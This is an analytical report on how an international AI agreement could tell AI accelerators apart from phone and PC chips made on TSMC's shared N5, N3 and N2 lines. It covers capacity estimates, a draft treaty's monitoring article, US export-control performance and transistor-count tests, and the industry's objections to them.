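# Separating AI accelerators from phone and PC chips in declarations of leading-edge chip production

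## Why phone chips and AI accelerators share production lines

In a declaration of chip production, a government or company tells an outside body how many chips its factories make and what kinds. An international agreement to limit or track the hardware behind advanced AI would rely on such declarations and on some way to check them. No such agreement is in force. One practical difficulty in drafting one is that the factories that make the most advanced AI chips also make phone and laptop processors, using the same machines.

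An agreement would single out AI accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running AI models in data centers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known. Phones and many PCs run on a system-on-chip (SoC), a processor that combines general computing, graphics and other functions. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm design their chips but do not manufacture them. They hire a foundry, a company that makes other firms' designs in its factories, or fabs. At the leading edge, the foundry is usually Taiwan's TSMC. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the advanced processors inside AI chips at around 90 percent, so an agreement would largely need to distinguish the two kinds of chip on TSMC's production lines.

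### From blank wafer to packaged chip

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank silicon disc 300 millimeters across enters the line. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, inside sealed carriers that move from machine to machine on an overhead rail. A fab's capacity is normally measured in wafer starts per month.

The fab then builds the chip layer by layer, and most layers go through a similar loop. One machine deposits a thin film of metal or insulator, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist using a patterned plate called a mask. Scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the exposed film, and a cleaning step strips off the remaining resist. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts,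 or polish the surface flat for the next layer. The early loops build transistors, and the later ones build the metal wiring between them. A leading-edge wafer goes through the loop dozens of times, for a total of more than a thousand steps and roughly three months or more in the fab.

A scanner cannot print a whole wafer at once. It exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, moves over, and exposes the next. One large accelerator die (a die is a single rectangular piece of patterned silicon) can fill most of that rectangle, while several phone dies fit in the same space. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and a die of area $S$, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

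$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where the second term allows for the partial dies lost around the edge. A phone processor of about 100 square millimeters gives some 640 dies per wafer. An accelerator die of 800 square millimeters gives about 65, before either figure loses anything to defects. A wafer is therefore a fair unit for a fab's capacity and a poor one for the number of chips that come out.

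After the last layer is finished, the wafer goes to testing. A fixture with thousands of fine contacts touches each die, and a tester runs signals through the die and records whether it works. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging, where machines mount them on a base, connect them and enclose them. Phone and accelerator chips look most different at this stage. A phone SoC usually gets a small package with ordinary memory on top, while most data-center accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins several dies closely with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some of this work happens at the foundry and some at outside assembly companies, but all of it happens after the wafer has left the shared production lines.

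### What changes between one product and the next

The sequence of steps inside the fab does not depend on what the finished chip is for. Scanners and etchers will process any design that follows the rules of its node, meaning its generation of manufacturing process. Each node's rules limit how narrow a line may be and how close two lines may sit. A design that follows them produces working transistors, whether they end up in a phone's image processor or in a block of matrix multipliers. TSMC's current leading nodes are N5, N3 and N2, also called 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, although the numbers no longer measure any particular feature. N4 is a refinement of N5.

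The foundry changes the mask set and the recipe from product to product. A mask set is a collection of plates that works for only one design. A recipe is the programmed settings (gas flows, temperatures, exposure doses, etch times) that each machine runs for a given lot. Most of a recipe is specific to the node and stays the same across customers. The rest varies because products differ in their number of wiring layers and their selection of transistor types, and because engineers tune doses and etch times to the density of the pattern. When a lot of accelerator wafers follows a lot of phone wafers into a scanner, the fab's software calls up a different recipe, the scanner loads a different mask, and production continues.

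Nodes also come in variants, but these do not separate AI accelerators from phone chips well, because both can use the same variant. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes N3B, the first variant of N3, as expensive and troubled by poor yields, and its successor N3E as a relaxed version with far fewer EUV layers. Google builds its TPU v7 accelerator on N3E, and Apple used the same variant for the A18 phone processor.

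In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how demand would divide between general-purpose processors (CPUs), GPUs and other accelerators. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no numbers but said that all of them use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies" and that TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers among them. He was talking about chips for AI data centers, so the remark does not by itself cover phones. Evidence that phone chips use the same technologies comes from what customers make on each node and from how TSMC markets its next one. In its annual report, TSMC describes that node, A14, due in volume in 2028, as optimized for high-performance computing, smartphone and AI applications.

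Capacity can even move between nodes. TSMC is converting N5 tools in Taiwan to N3 production, and Wei also spoke of "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes" (N7 is the generation before N5). Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC has been sending certain process layers to other fabs to free N3 capacity. A wafer that starts in one building may therefore get some of its layers in another, so a declaration by site would need a rule for which building's total includes it.

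### Who buys the capacity

The main products on N5 and N3 fall into the same four groups. The N3 column below follows Chiam and colleagues.

| | N5 and N4 | N3 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processors | Apple A14 and A15; Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Gen 3 | Apple A17 to A19; Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite; MediaTek Dimensity |
| PC processors | Apple M1 and M2; AMD Ryzen 7000 | Apple M3 to M5; Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake |
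| AI accelerators | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Nvidia Rubin; Google TPU v7 and v8; Amazon Trainium3; AMD MI350X |
| Other data-center chips | Nvidia Grace host processor | Nvidia Vera host processor; NVLink 6, Spectrum 6 and Tomahawk 6 network switches |

N3 began to earn revenue in 2023, and for its first years most of the demand came from phones and PCs, while accelerators stayed a generation behind. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* (2025) credited data-center accelerators with keeping N5 revenue high as late as the third quarter of 2025. In 2026 the main accelerator families all moved, at about the same time, to N3 lines that Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were already using.

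N2 is newer, and its list of products is shorter. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, reports that phone-chip companies began moving selected flagship processors to N2 in 2026 and expects that a capacity shortage may keep them dividing their products between nodes through 2027. Among accelerators, AMD's MI400 uses N2 for its compute dies and N3 for other dies in the same package.

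Supply-chain sources told Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that Nvidia, an accelerator company, and Apple, a phone company, continue to dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. They also said that Annapurna, the chip-design arm of Amazon's cloud business, was getting more N3 capacity.

### How much capacity there is

TSMC's quarterly figures give each node's share of wafer revenue, but not the number of wafers made per month. In the second quarter of 2026, N5 (including N4) brought in 33 percent of wafer revenue, N3 30 percent and N2 3 percent. In the third quarter, N3 rose to 33 percent and N2 to 8 percent, while N5 fell to 28 percent, according to company results reported in *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026).

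These shares are a poor guide to capacity because wafers on newer nodes sell for more and prices change. N5's share fell by a quarter in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 37 percent (TSMC, 2025), while total revenue in Taiwan dollars grew by 50.9 percent. If wafer sales stayed a constant part of total revenue, N5 revenue rose by about 14 percent.

The monthly wafer figures come from press reports, which got them from suppliers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean report that relays Taiwan's United Daily News, gives N3 figures of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) estimates 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter of 2026 and names the Fab 18 complex in southern Taiwan as the main N3 site. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly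 capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) also gives 180,000 for N3 at the end of 2026, perhaps sooner, and nearly 100,000 for N2. For N2, 정 gives a slightly lower figure of 90,000 by the end of 2026, and 110,000 by mid-2027.

The matching figures of 180,000 are less independent than they look, because TechNode's comes from Economic Daily News, which belongs to the same publishing group as United Daily News, and both papers rely on supply-chain sources. The estimates are good enough to show that N3 is the larger of the two newest nodes and that both are growing fast, but not to serve as a baseline for a treaty. At the die counts given earlier, a dispute over 10,000 N2 wafers a month would involve about 77 million phone processors a year before defects, or nearly 4 million working large accelerator dies even if half failed.

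### The AI share of N3 and the move to N2

The most specific public estimate of how N3 output is divided among products comes from Chiam and colleagues (March 2026). In their model, AI-related chips take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, and most of the rest goes to phone chips and CPUs. Both percentages come from SemiAnalysis's own models of foundry supply and accelerator shipments. They cannot be checked against TSMC's figures because TSMC does not publish N3 output by product.

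The "AI-related" group includes accelerators, the host CPUs that feed them work, and the chips that switch traffic between them. Accelerators alone must therefore take less than 60 percent in 2026, though the published percentages don't show how much less. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis, assigns the whole 86 percent to AI accelerators. The gap between AI-related chips and accelerators may also be widening. In July, TSMC described a resurgence of CPUs in AI data centers as AI agents spread. A declaration that reported "AI chips" without defining the group would be ambiguous in the same way, by tens of thousands of wafers a month.

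The phone business is still large in absolute terms. In the March model, smartphones account for 437,000 N3 wafer starts in 2026. Press estimates of N3 capacity average out to roughly 1.9 million wafers over the year, which would put phones at a little under a quarter of the total. This share is rough because the two numbers come from different sources, but it is consistent with a non-AI share of about 40 percent that also includes a substantial number of CPUs.

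TSMC's later results are consistent with the model, though they don't test its percentages. The company sorts revenue by "platform". High-performance computing (HPC) made up 57 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Statementdog's transcript of that quarter's earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), and 66 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The smartphone share fell from 30 percent to 22 percent. HPC revenue grew by about 40 percent between those quarters, to about $26.5 billion, while smartphone revenue fell by about a tenth. Part of the smartphone decline is seasonal, since new phones ship in the third quarter. TSMC's HPC category includes PC processors as well as data-center chips, so its published figures already combine two of the product classes that a declaration would have to separate.

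Inspection might be easier on N3 once the node is 86 percent AI-related, but N3 reaches that share partly because phone chips are moving to N2, as Chiam and colleagues note. Tight N3 supply is hastening the move. N2 then becomes the shared node. It is already used for flagship phone chips and AMD's accelerator dies, and its share of wafer revenue rose from 3 to 8 percent in one quarter. Wei also reported strong interest in A14 from both smartphone and AI customers. An agreement written around today's most mixed node would need rewriting every two or three years.

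### What a draft agreement would require of a fab

The fullest draft text on this point is Article VI of the agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement would bring the United States, China and eventually most other countries into a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. To enforce the cap, the coalition has to know where AI chips are, and Article VI applies to chips from the moment of manufacture. Scher and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

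Under paragraph 1, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Monitoring would start with the fabrication of the main logic dies and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer until the chips are installed in a declared data center. Paragraph 2 halts production of AI chips where tracking is not feasible, until it becomes feasible. Paragraph 3 provides for oversight when a monitored fab closes or changes its purpose. Paragraph 7 lets the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit total annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips it could use after leaving the agreement.

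Under the trade rules, AI chips may move between member countries with a presumption of approval, but the technical body tracks every transfer. Other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made on a 28-nanometer process or better, move between members without restriction under the article and need authorization only when they go to non-members.

Some of the draft's provisions would work on a shared line without dividing its output. The words "potentially producing" would cover an N3 fab making only phone chips one month, since the same tools could make accelerators the next. But a halt on AI chips alone, a limit on annual production and a lighter rule for phone processors all require someone to determine which wafers hold AI chips. The draft leaves this to an annex that does not yet exist. Bracketed notes defer the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and "relevant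 hardware", along with the monitoring methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that the same processes produce smartphone chips and AI chips, but they consider the chips themselves "easily differentiated" because current AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiply components. They also write that a chip's function is hard to discern from its outward characteristics and that no bright line separates AI chips from others. The "easily differentiated" claim is easier to defend for a finished accelerator than for a wafer, because HBM joins the logic die only in packaging, after the wafer has left the fab. An inspector on the production line would have to rely on something other than HBM.

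Their description of the supply chain is also already out of date. In 2025 they wrote that most AI chips came from TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants supported. Accelerators are now made on N3, and TSMC is adding three more N3 fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Inspectors would need access in all three places, and Taiwan would need a special arrangement. The draft suggests following the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

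Scher and colleagues propose banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Phone and PC chip production would continue, and inspectors would still have to confirm that the fabs were making nothing else.

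## Which chips would count as AI accelerators

The term "AI accelerator" describes a finished product that has one or more dies in a package, usually with memory, and is configured and sold for data centers. A wafer carries only dies, and the same die can go into products that an agreement would treat differently.

Nvidia's H100 and H20 accelerators, for example, use the same die design. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and disabled much of the arithmetic circuitry on finished dies to keep the chip under US export limits. An H100 can do almost seven times as much AI arithmetic as an H20. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center accelerator, uses the same die design as the RTX 4070, a gaming card. The two perform about equally and differ mainly in memory, cooling and intended buyer. In its Zen 4 generation, AMD used the same N5 processor die design in Ryzen desktop chips and Epyc server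 chips, and some Epyc servers host AI accelerators.

A foundry may know which design is on such a wafer without knowing the product class. An agreement could set a default, such as counting every die of a design in the most restricted class that any of its products belongs to, until packaging records show which product the die went into. All RTX 4070 wafers would then count as accelerator wafers at first, so the accelerator total would start too high and fall as packagers reported what they had built.

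### The dies in an AI server

The main logic dies in an AI server are compute dies, input-output dies, host processors and network switches. Compute dies carry out the matrix arithmetic. Input-output dies connect them to memory and to other packages, although some accelerators build those functions into the compute die. AMD's MI350X has eight compute dies made on N3, stacked on two input-output dies made on N6, an older node.

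A definition of AI chips could be narrow and cover only the packages that do the AI arithmetic, or broad and cover all the main logic that an AI server needs.

| Die | Examples | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Nvidia Blackwell; Google TPU v7 | Yes | Yes |
| Input-output | N6 dies in AMD's MI350X | Only as part of the accelerator package | Yes |
| Host processor | Nvidia Grace and Vera; AMD Epyc | No | Yes |
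| Network switch | NVLink 6; Tomahawk 6 | No | Yes |

SemiAnalysis used a broad definition in its estimates of the AI share of N3. The narrow definition is better suited to a cap on the scale of training, since a switch cannot train a model. It is also easier to apply. Host processors and switches also go into ordinary cloud data centers, so counting them adds more dies whose destination the foundry does not know.

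A declaration with three product classes (accelerators, other data-center chips, and phone and PC chips) could report both totals. It would still need rules for shared dies and for high-end gaming cards, which people buy for PCs but which can do as much arithmetic as some accelerators.

### The US performance test

US export law already has a working definition of an AI chip, in a category called 3A090. The legal text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The test uses two numbers. One is total processing performance (TPP), which adds up the arithmetic capacity of every processing unit on the chip:

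$$\text{TPP} = \sum_i 2 \times M_i \times b_i$$

Here $M_i$ is a unit's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and $b_i$ is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of matrix multiplication, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the datasheet rate times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

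The other number is performance density, which divides TPP by die area:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

The area $A$, in square millimeters, covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. All current leading-edge nodes use them. The thresholds are:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
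| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers is exempt from both categories unless its TPP reaches 4,800. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM based on its memory bandwidth per unit of area.

The next table applies the test to three chips. The performance figures and transistor counts come from Nvidia and Apple, and the area of the Apple die comes from teardowns.

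| | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia RTX 5090 | Apple A17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Data-center accelerator | Gaming card | Phone SoC |
| Peak rate (trillions per second) | 989 at 16 bits | 1,676 at 4 bits | 35 at 8 bits |
| TPP | 15,830 | 6,704 | 280 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 750 mm² | 104 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 92 billion | 19 billion |
| Result | 3A090.a | 3A090.a, with license exceptions | Outside |

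Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip half the values because they are zero. The legal formula uses dense matrices, which halves the rate. The A17 Pro figure covers only Apple's neural engine. Adding the graphics units brings the TPP to roughly 350, still less than a quarter of the lowest threshold.

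The test separates phones from accelerators by a wide margin, and the difficult cases are the chips in between. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card, but its TPP is above 4,800, so it stays in 3A090.a. For China, Nvidia sells the RTX 5090 D, which uses the same die with its AI throughput limited to a TPP of 4,750. The L4 and RTX 4070 both have a TPP of about 1,900 and a density above 5.92. The L4 is in 3A090.a because Nvidia sells it for data centers, while the RTX 4070 is exempt because it is not sold for that use. Since the two cards share a die, a fab could not apply the data-center criterion to a wafer.

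The H20 shows how a designer can work around the thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit in 3A090.b, and its die area of 814 square millimeters gives it a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. It therefore fell outside both categories, although Nvidia built it for data centers and gave it a large amount of HBM. The US government imposed a separate license requirement on it in April 2025. Adding die area can also take a chip out of these categories because it lowers the density. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,399 is in 3A090.a if its dies cover 405 square millimeters or less, in 3A090.b if they cover more than that but no more than about 750, and in neither if they are larger.

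Host processors can also exceed the threshold for AI accelerators. Each core in Intel's recent Xeon server processors has a matrix unit that performs 2,048 eight-bit operations per clock cycle. At 2.5 gigahertz, 128 such cores would reach about 655 trillion operations per second, a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,200. A definition based only on TPP would count that processor as an accelerator.

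The thresholds determine only which chips need a license. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register 2026), the government reviews some exports case by case if the chips fall below a further set of performance criteria. Applicants must also make certifications about supply to US customers and foundry capacity. An agreement might likewise need one threshold for declaring a chip and a higher one for restricting it.

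### The foundry due diligence rule

TPP is a property of the finished, configured chip, so a foundry relies on the designer for the figure. If the figure is false, the foundry has little to check it against, as became clear when TSMC made dies for a customer that passed them to Huawei. Contracts may also bar foundries from analyzing design files. The January 2025 rule therefore added a test for foundries based on node and transistor count, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considered easier to verify.

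Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to look more closely at products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The Bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to build it into a more powerful package.

The rule covers every logic chip made at a node of "16/14 nanometers" or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or an OSAT (an outside company that assembles, packages and tests chips) wants to export such a chip or transfer it within a country, the rule presumes that the chip belongs to 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Every phone processor made on N5, N3 or N2 is therefore presumed to be a data-center chip until someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, which can overcome it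 in three ways.

A chip is treated as outside 3A090.a if an "approved" or "authorized" designer provides a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density that puts it outside. The Bureau initially approved 33 companies, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Authorized designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that the US considers lower-risk, with no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry reports this information to the Bureau every quarter, including product names and quantities sold.

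A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, can attest that the packaged chip is below a transistor limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the rule lists approved designers and OSATs but not approved foundries, so this route depends on where the packaging happens.

An OSAT on the Bureau's approved list that packages the chip can make the same attestation. The original list had 24 companies, including ASE and Amkor as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

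Both packaging routes use the same limits. The packaged chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later. The text has no higher limit for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit falls back to 30 billion that year.

### How the rule counts transistors

The limits apply to the "aggregated approximated transistor count" of the final package. This is a sum over all its logic dies made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors:

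$$T = \sum_j \rho_j A_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the area of die $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the number of transistors its node can fit in a square millimeter. The sum accounts for customers who order several modest dies and combine them later. It also includes input-output dies, even though they do none of the AI arithmetic.

Real designs never fill the whole die at the node's maximum density, so the formula tends to overstate the count. The Bureau accepts this because a chip that passes on the high estimate would also pass on the true count. For close cases, the foundry or OSAT may instead run standard design software on the layout file and estimate its number of "both active and passive" transistors.

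If a node can fit 200 million transistors into a square millimeter, a package would reach the limit of 30 billion at 150 square millimeters of die. A phone processor of 100 square millimeters would be well under the limit, at 20 billion. Apple's M4, a processor for PCs and tablets, has 28 billion transistors on a die of about 165 square millimeters. The area formula would give 33 billion, so the M4 would fall under the limit only if its transistors were counted from the layout file.

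Area has an advantage over TPP as a measure for inspectors because disabling circuits does not change it. An H20 and an H100, for example, have the same transistor count. However, resolving a close case requires the layout file, which designers guard closely.

The rule's legal drafting is less clear than its method. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the presumption holds for chips exceeding the limits. The corresponding paragraph of the regulation refers instead to chips whose count "is below 30 billion transistors", which reverses the meaning. The Bureau's February 2025 correction fixed an error in the license table but reprinted that paragraph unchanged. Foundries can work out the intention from the rest of the rule, but in a treaty between rivals, a party could exploit the same error.

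### The rule in December 2026

The presumption is still in force, but the rules on who can overcome it have changed. Designers in the lower-risk countries originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approved status if they wanted to remain authorized. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026. Until then, they count as authorized without applying if they meet the reporting conditions. Afterward, a designer that is not yet approved must have an application on file, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applied.

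For more than a year there was some doubt about whether the foundry rule applied. It relied on a worldwide license requirement introduced by a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), asked the Bureau to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it since it took effect.

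The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement. It keeps the foundry presumption but makes it harder for some designers to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The law firm's list of the rule's main changes includes no new performance thresholds for 3A090. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027.

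*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean trade newspaper, reports that the US government has sharply cut back the approved-OSAT route for designers in third countries to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad. The article also raises concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms.

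The packaging routes matter for products like Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors made on TSMC's N3E. Because Xiaomi is based in China, it could be neither approved nor authorized, so under the original rule its chip could overcome the presumption only through a packager's transistor count. At 19 billion, it would have passed comfortably. The November change reduces the options for designers in countries, including China, that need a license for AI chips, so whether a phone chip escapes the presumption now depends less on the chip itself and more on who designed it.

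### The limits applied to real chips

The limits work well for most phone processors but poorly for larger PC processors, and they miss some accelerators. The table uses the designers' own transistor counts. The H100 is the only one of these chips with HBM, so the higher limits do not apply to it.

| Chip | Transistors | Below limit in 2026 (30 billion) | Below limit in 2027 (35 billion without HBM) | Below limit in 2029 (40 billion without HBM) | In 3A090.a on performance and marketing |
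|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | 19 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 (phone) | 29.1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple M3 Pro (PC) | 37 billion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Apple M3 Max (PC) | 92 billion | No | No | No | No |
| Groq's first-generation processor (accelerator) | 26.8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 (accelerator) | 35.8 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
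| Nvidia H100 (accelerator) | 80 billion | No | No | No | Yes |

If chips were classified by transistor count alone, a fab making Apple's M3 Max or M3 Ultra would appear to be making AI accelerators. The M3 Max has more transistors than Nvidia's H100, but it uses much of its area for general-purpose cores, graphics, media circuits and on-chip memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is probably around 750. The M3 Ultra, which joins two M3 Max dies, has 184 billion transistors.

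Phone chips are also approaching the limit. Apple's A14 had 11.8 billion transistors in 2020, the A17 Pro had 19 billion in 2023, and MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 had 29.1 billion in 2024. The higher limits for chips without HBM leave more room for phone processors, but they also allow some accelerators that use other memory to fall under the limit. The L4 uses ordinary graphics memory, and its actual transistor count would be below the limit by 2029.

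Groq's first-generation processor would pass the transistor test today. It is a data-center accelerator made on a 14-nanometer process, and it keeps its working data in memory on the die instead of HBM. Groq rated it at 750 trillion eight-bit operations per second, a TPP of 6,000, well above the 3A090.a threshold. A large share of its circuitry does matrix arithmetic, so it needs fewer transistors for a given TPP than a PC processor. Passing would remove the presumption, but 3A090.a would still cover the chip, and a foundry that knew its real performance would still need any required license.

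Some accelerators have no HBM, which weakens the argument in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement that HBM makes accelerators easy to recognize. Cerebras builds an accelerator from nearly an entire N5 wafer, with 4 trillion transistors and no HBM. A test that required both HBM and a high transistor count would miss it. The US rule avoids this gap by applying a transistor limit whether or not a chip has HBM.

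In practice, Apple's large processors are not a problem under the US rule, because Apple is an approved designer and can state their performance itself. The companies behind the other main N3 products, including Qualcomm, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, are also approved, so the transistor limits matter mostly for designers that the US government has not vetted. An international agreement could not rely on vetting in the same way, because neither China nor the United States would have much reason to accept what the other's designers, such as Huawei or Nvidia, state about their own chips. An agreement could reuse the rule's presumption and the packager's count, but for large PC processors it would need a further test that does not depend on trusting the designer.

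### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body for US chipmakers, sent comments to the Bureau in March 2025. Several concern products that any declaration by wafer would also have to deal with.

The association asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be useful for AI training. At the density used above, such a chip would cover at most 50 square millimeters. An exemption would spare foundries a lot of paperwork on small products, but a dozen dies of 9 billion transistors each would together have more transistors than an H100. The association anticipated this and suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or equivalent features, such as direct die-to-die connections. That would close most of the loophole, but someone would have to confirm that the chips lacked those connections.

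A "multi-project wafer" carries prototype designs from several customers, who share the cost and usually get a few hundred dies of each design. Such a wafer may contain more than one product class, so a declaration would have to count it by die or by area. The association asked for a full exemption for these wafers or, failing that, an exemption for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Ten wafers could hold about 650 large accelerator dies, before subtracting defective ones. This is small compared with annual accelerator output, but the proposal sets no annual limit, and a customer that used the full 600 dies every month would receive 7,200 in a year. A yearly cap would keep the exemption to prototypes.

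It also asked the Bureau to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, even if they go to an OSAT for packaging before coming back. These chips never reach a customer. A declaration could list them on a separate line, with a record of each wafer's return or destruction.

The objection is harder to answer on timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, a foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafer, and the packaged chip does not yet exist. The OSAT can describe only the package it plans to build, and even for that it may need technical details from the foundry. Any declaration that assigned wafers to product classes before packaging would have the same weakness, because it would record a plan that someone would later have to compare with the finished chips. The association added that a company that only tests chips cannot validate the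 transistor count, and that whoever does the packaging should provide the attestation.

The last of these objections concerns "dummy" transistors, non-functional structures that designers add so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The association wanted the Bureau to exclude them because they contribute nothing to performance. The rule does not mention dummies by name, but its instruction to count "both active and passive" transistors seems to include them. This could matter for a chip close to the limit, such as MediaTek's Dimensity 9400. If the company's figure of 29.1 billion transistors leaves dummies out, adding about 3 percent would push the chip over 30 billion. Counting dummies would still make verification easier, because an inspector could count every transistor in a layout without deciding what each one does. Excluding them would invite disputes about which transistors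 are dummies.

The 2026 rule changes do not address these requests. The April rule changed only the application date. The Bureau's summary of the November rule describes fewer ways to overcome the presumption and mentions no exemption for small chips, prototype wafers or dummy transistors.

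## Whether declared wafer capacity can be split by product class

An agreement that defines product classes must also specify what a fab would count in each one. A fab could declare its installed capacity, its planned allocation among products, the wafers it started or the good dies it finished. People often call all four "capacity", but they commit the fab to different things, and inspectors could check them at different times.

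| Declared quantity | What it commits the fab to | When inspectors can check it | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Having only the listed tools and starting no more than a stated number of wafers | Any day, against the tools in the building | Within months, as tools arrive or change node |
| Planned allocation | Nothing firm, unless changes require notice | After the quarter, against actual starts | As soon as a customer changes an order |
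| Wafer starts | An accurate count of the wafers of each design that entered the line | From the first day, while the wafers are in the fab | Never, but some wafers will fail |
| Finished good dies | An accurate count of usable output | After testing, three months or more after the start | Never, but some dies have no final class until packaging |

Installed capacity changes more slowly than orders, but N3 capacity is growing fast. It would increase by nearly 10 percent a quarter during 2026, according to press figures relayed by 정. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100 percent of nameplate capacity in the second half of the year, so a demonstrated maximum would be safer to declare than the nameplate figure. The declared figure should also cover only one fab and one node. A single total would mean very little for a site like the one in Kumamoto, Japan, where TSMC plans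 to offer processes from 40 nanometers down to 3.

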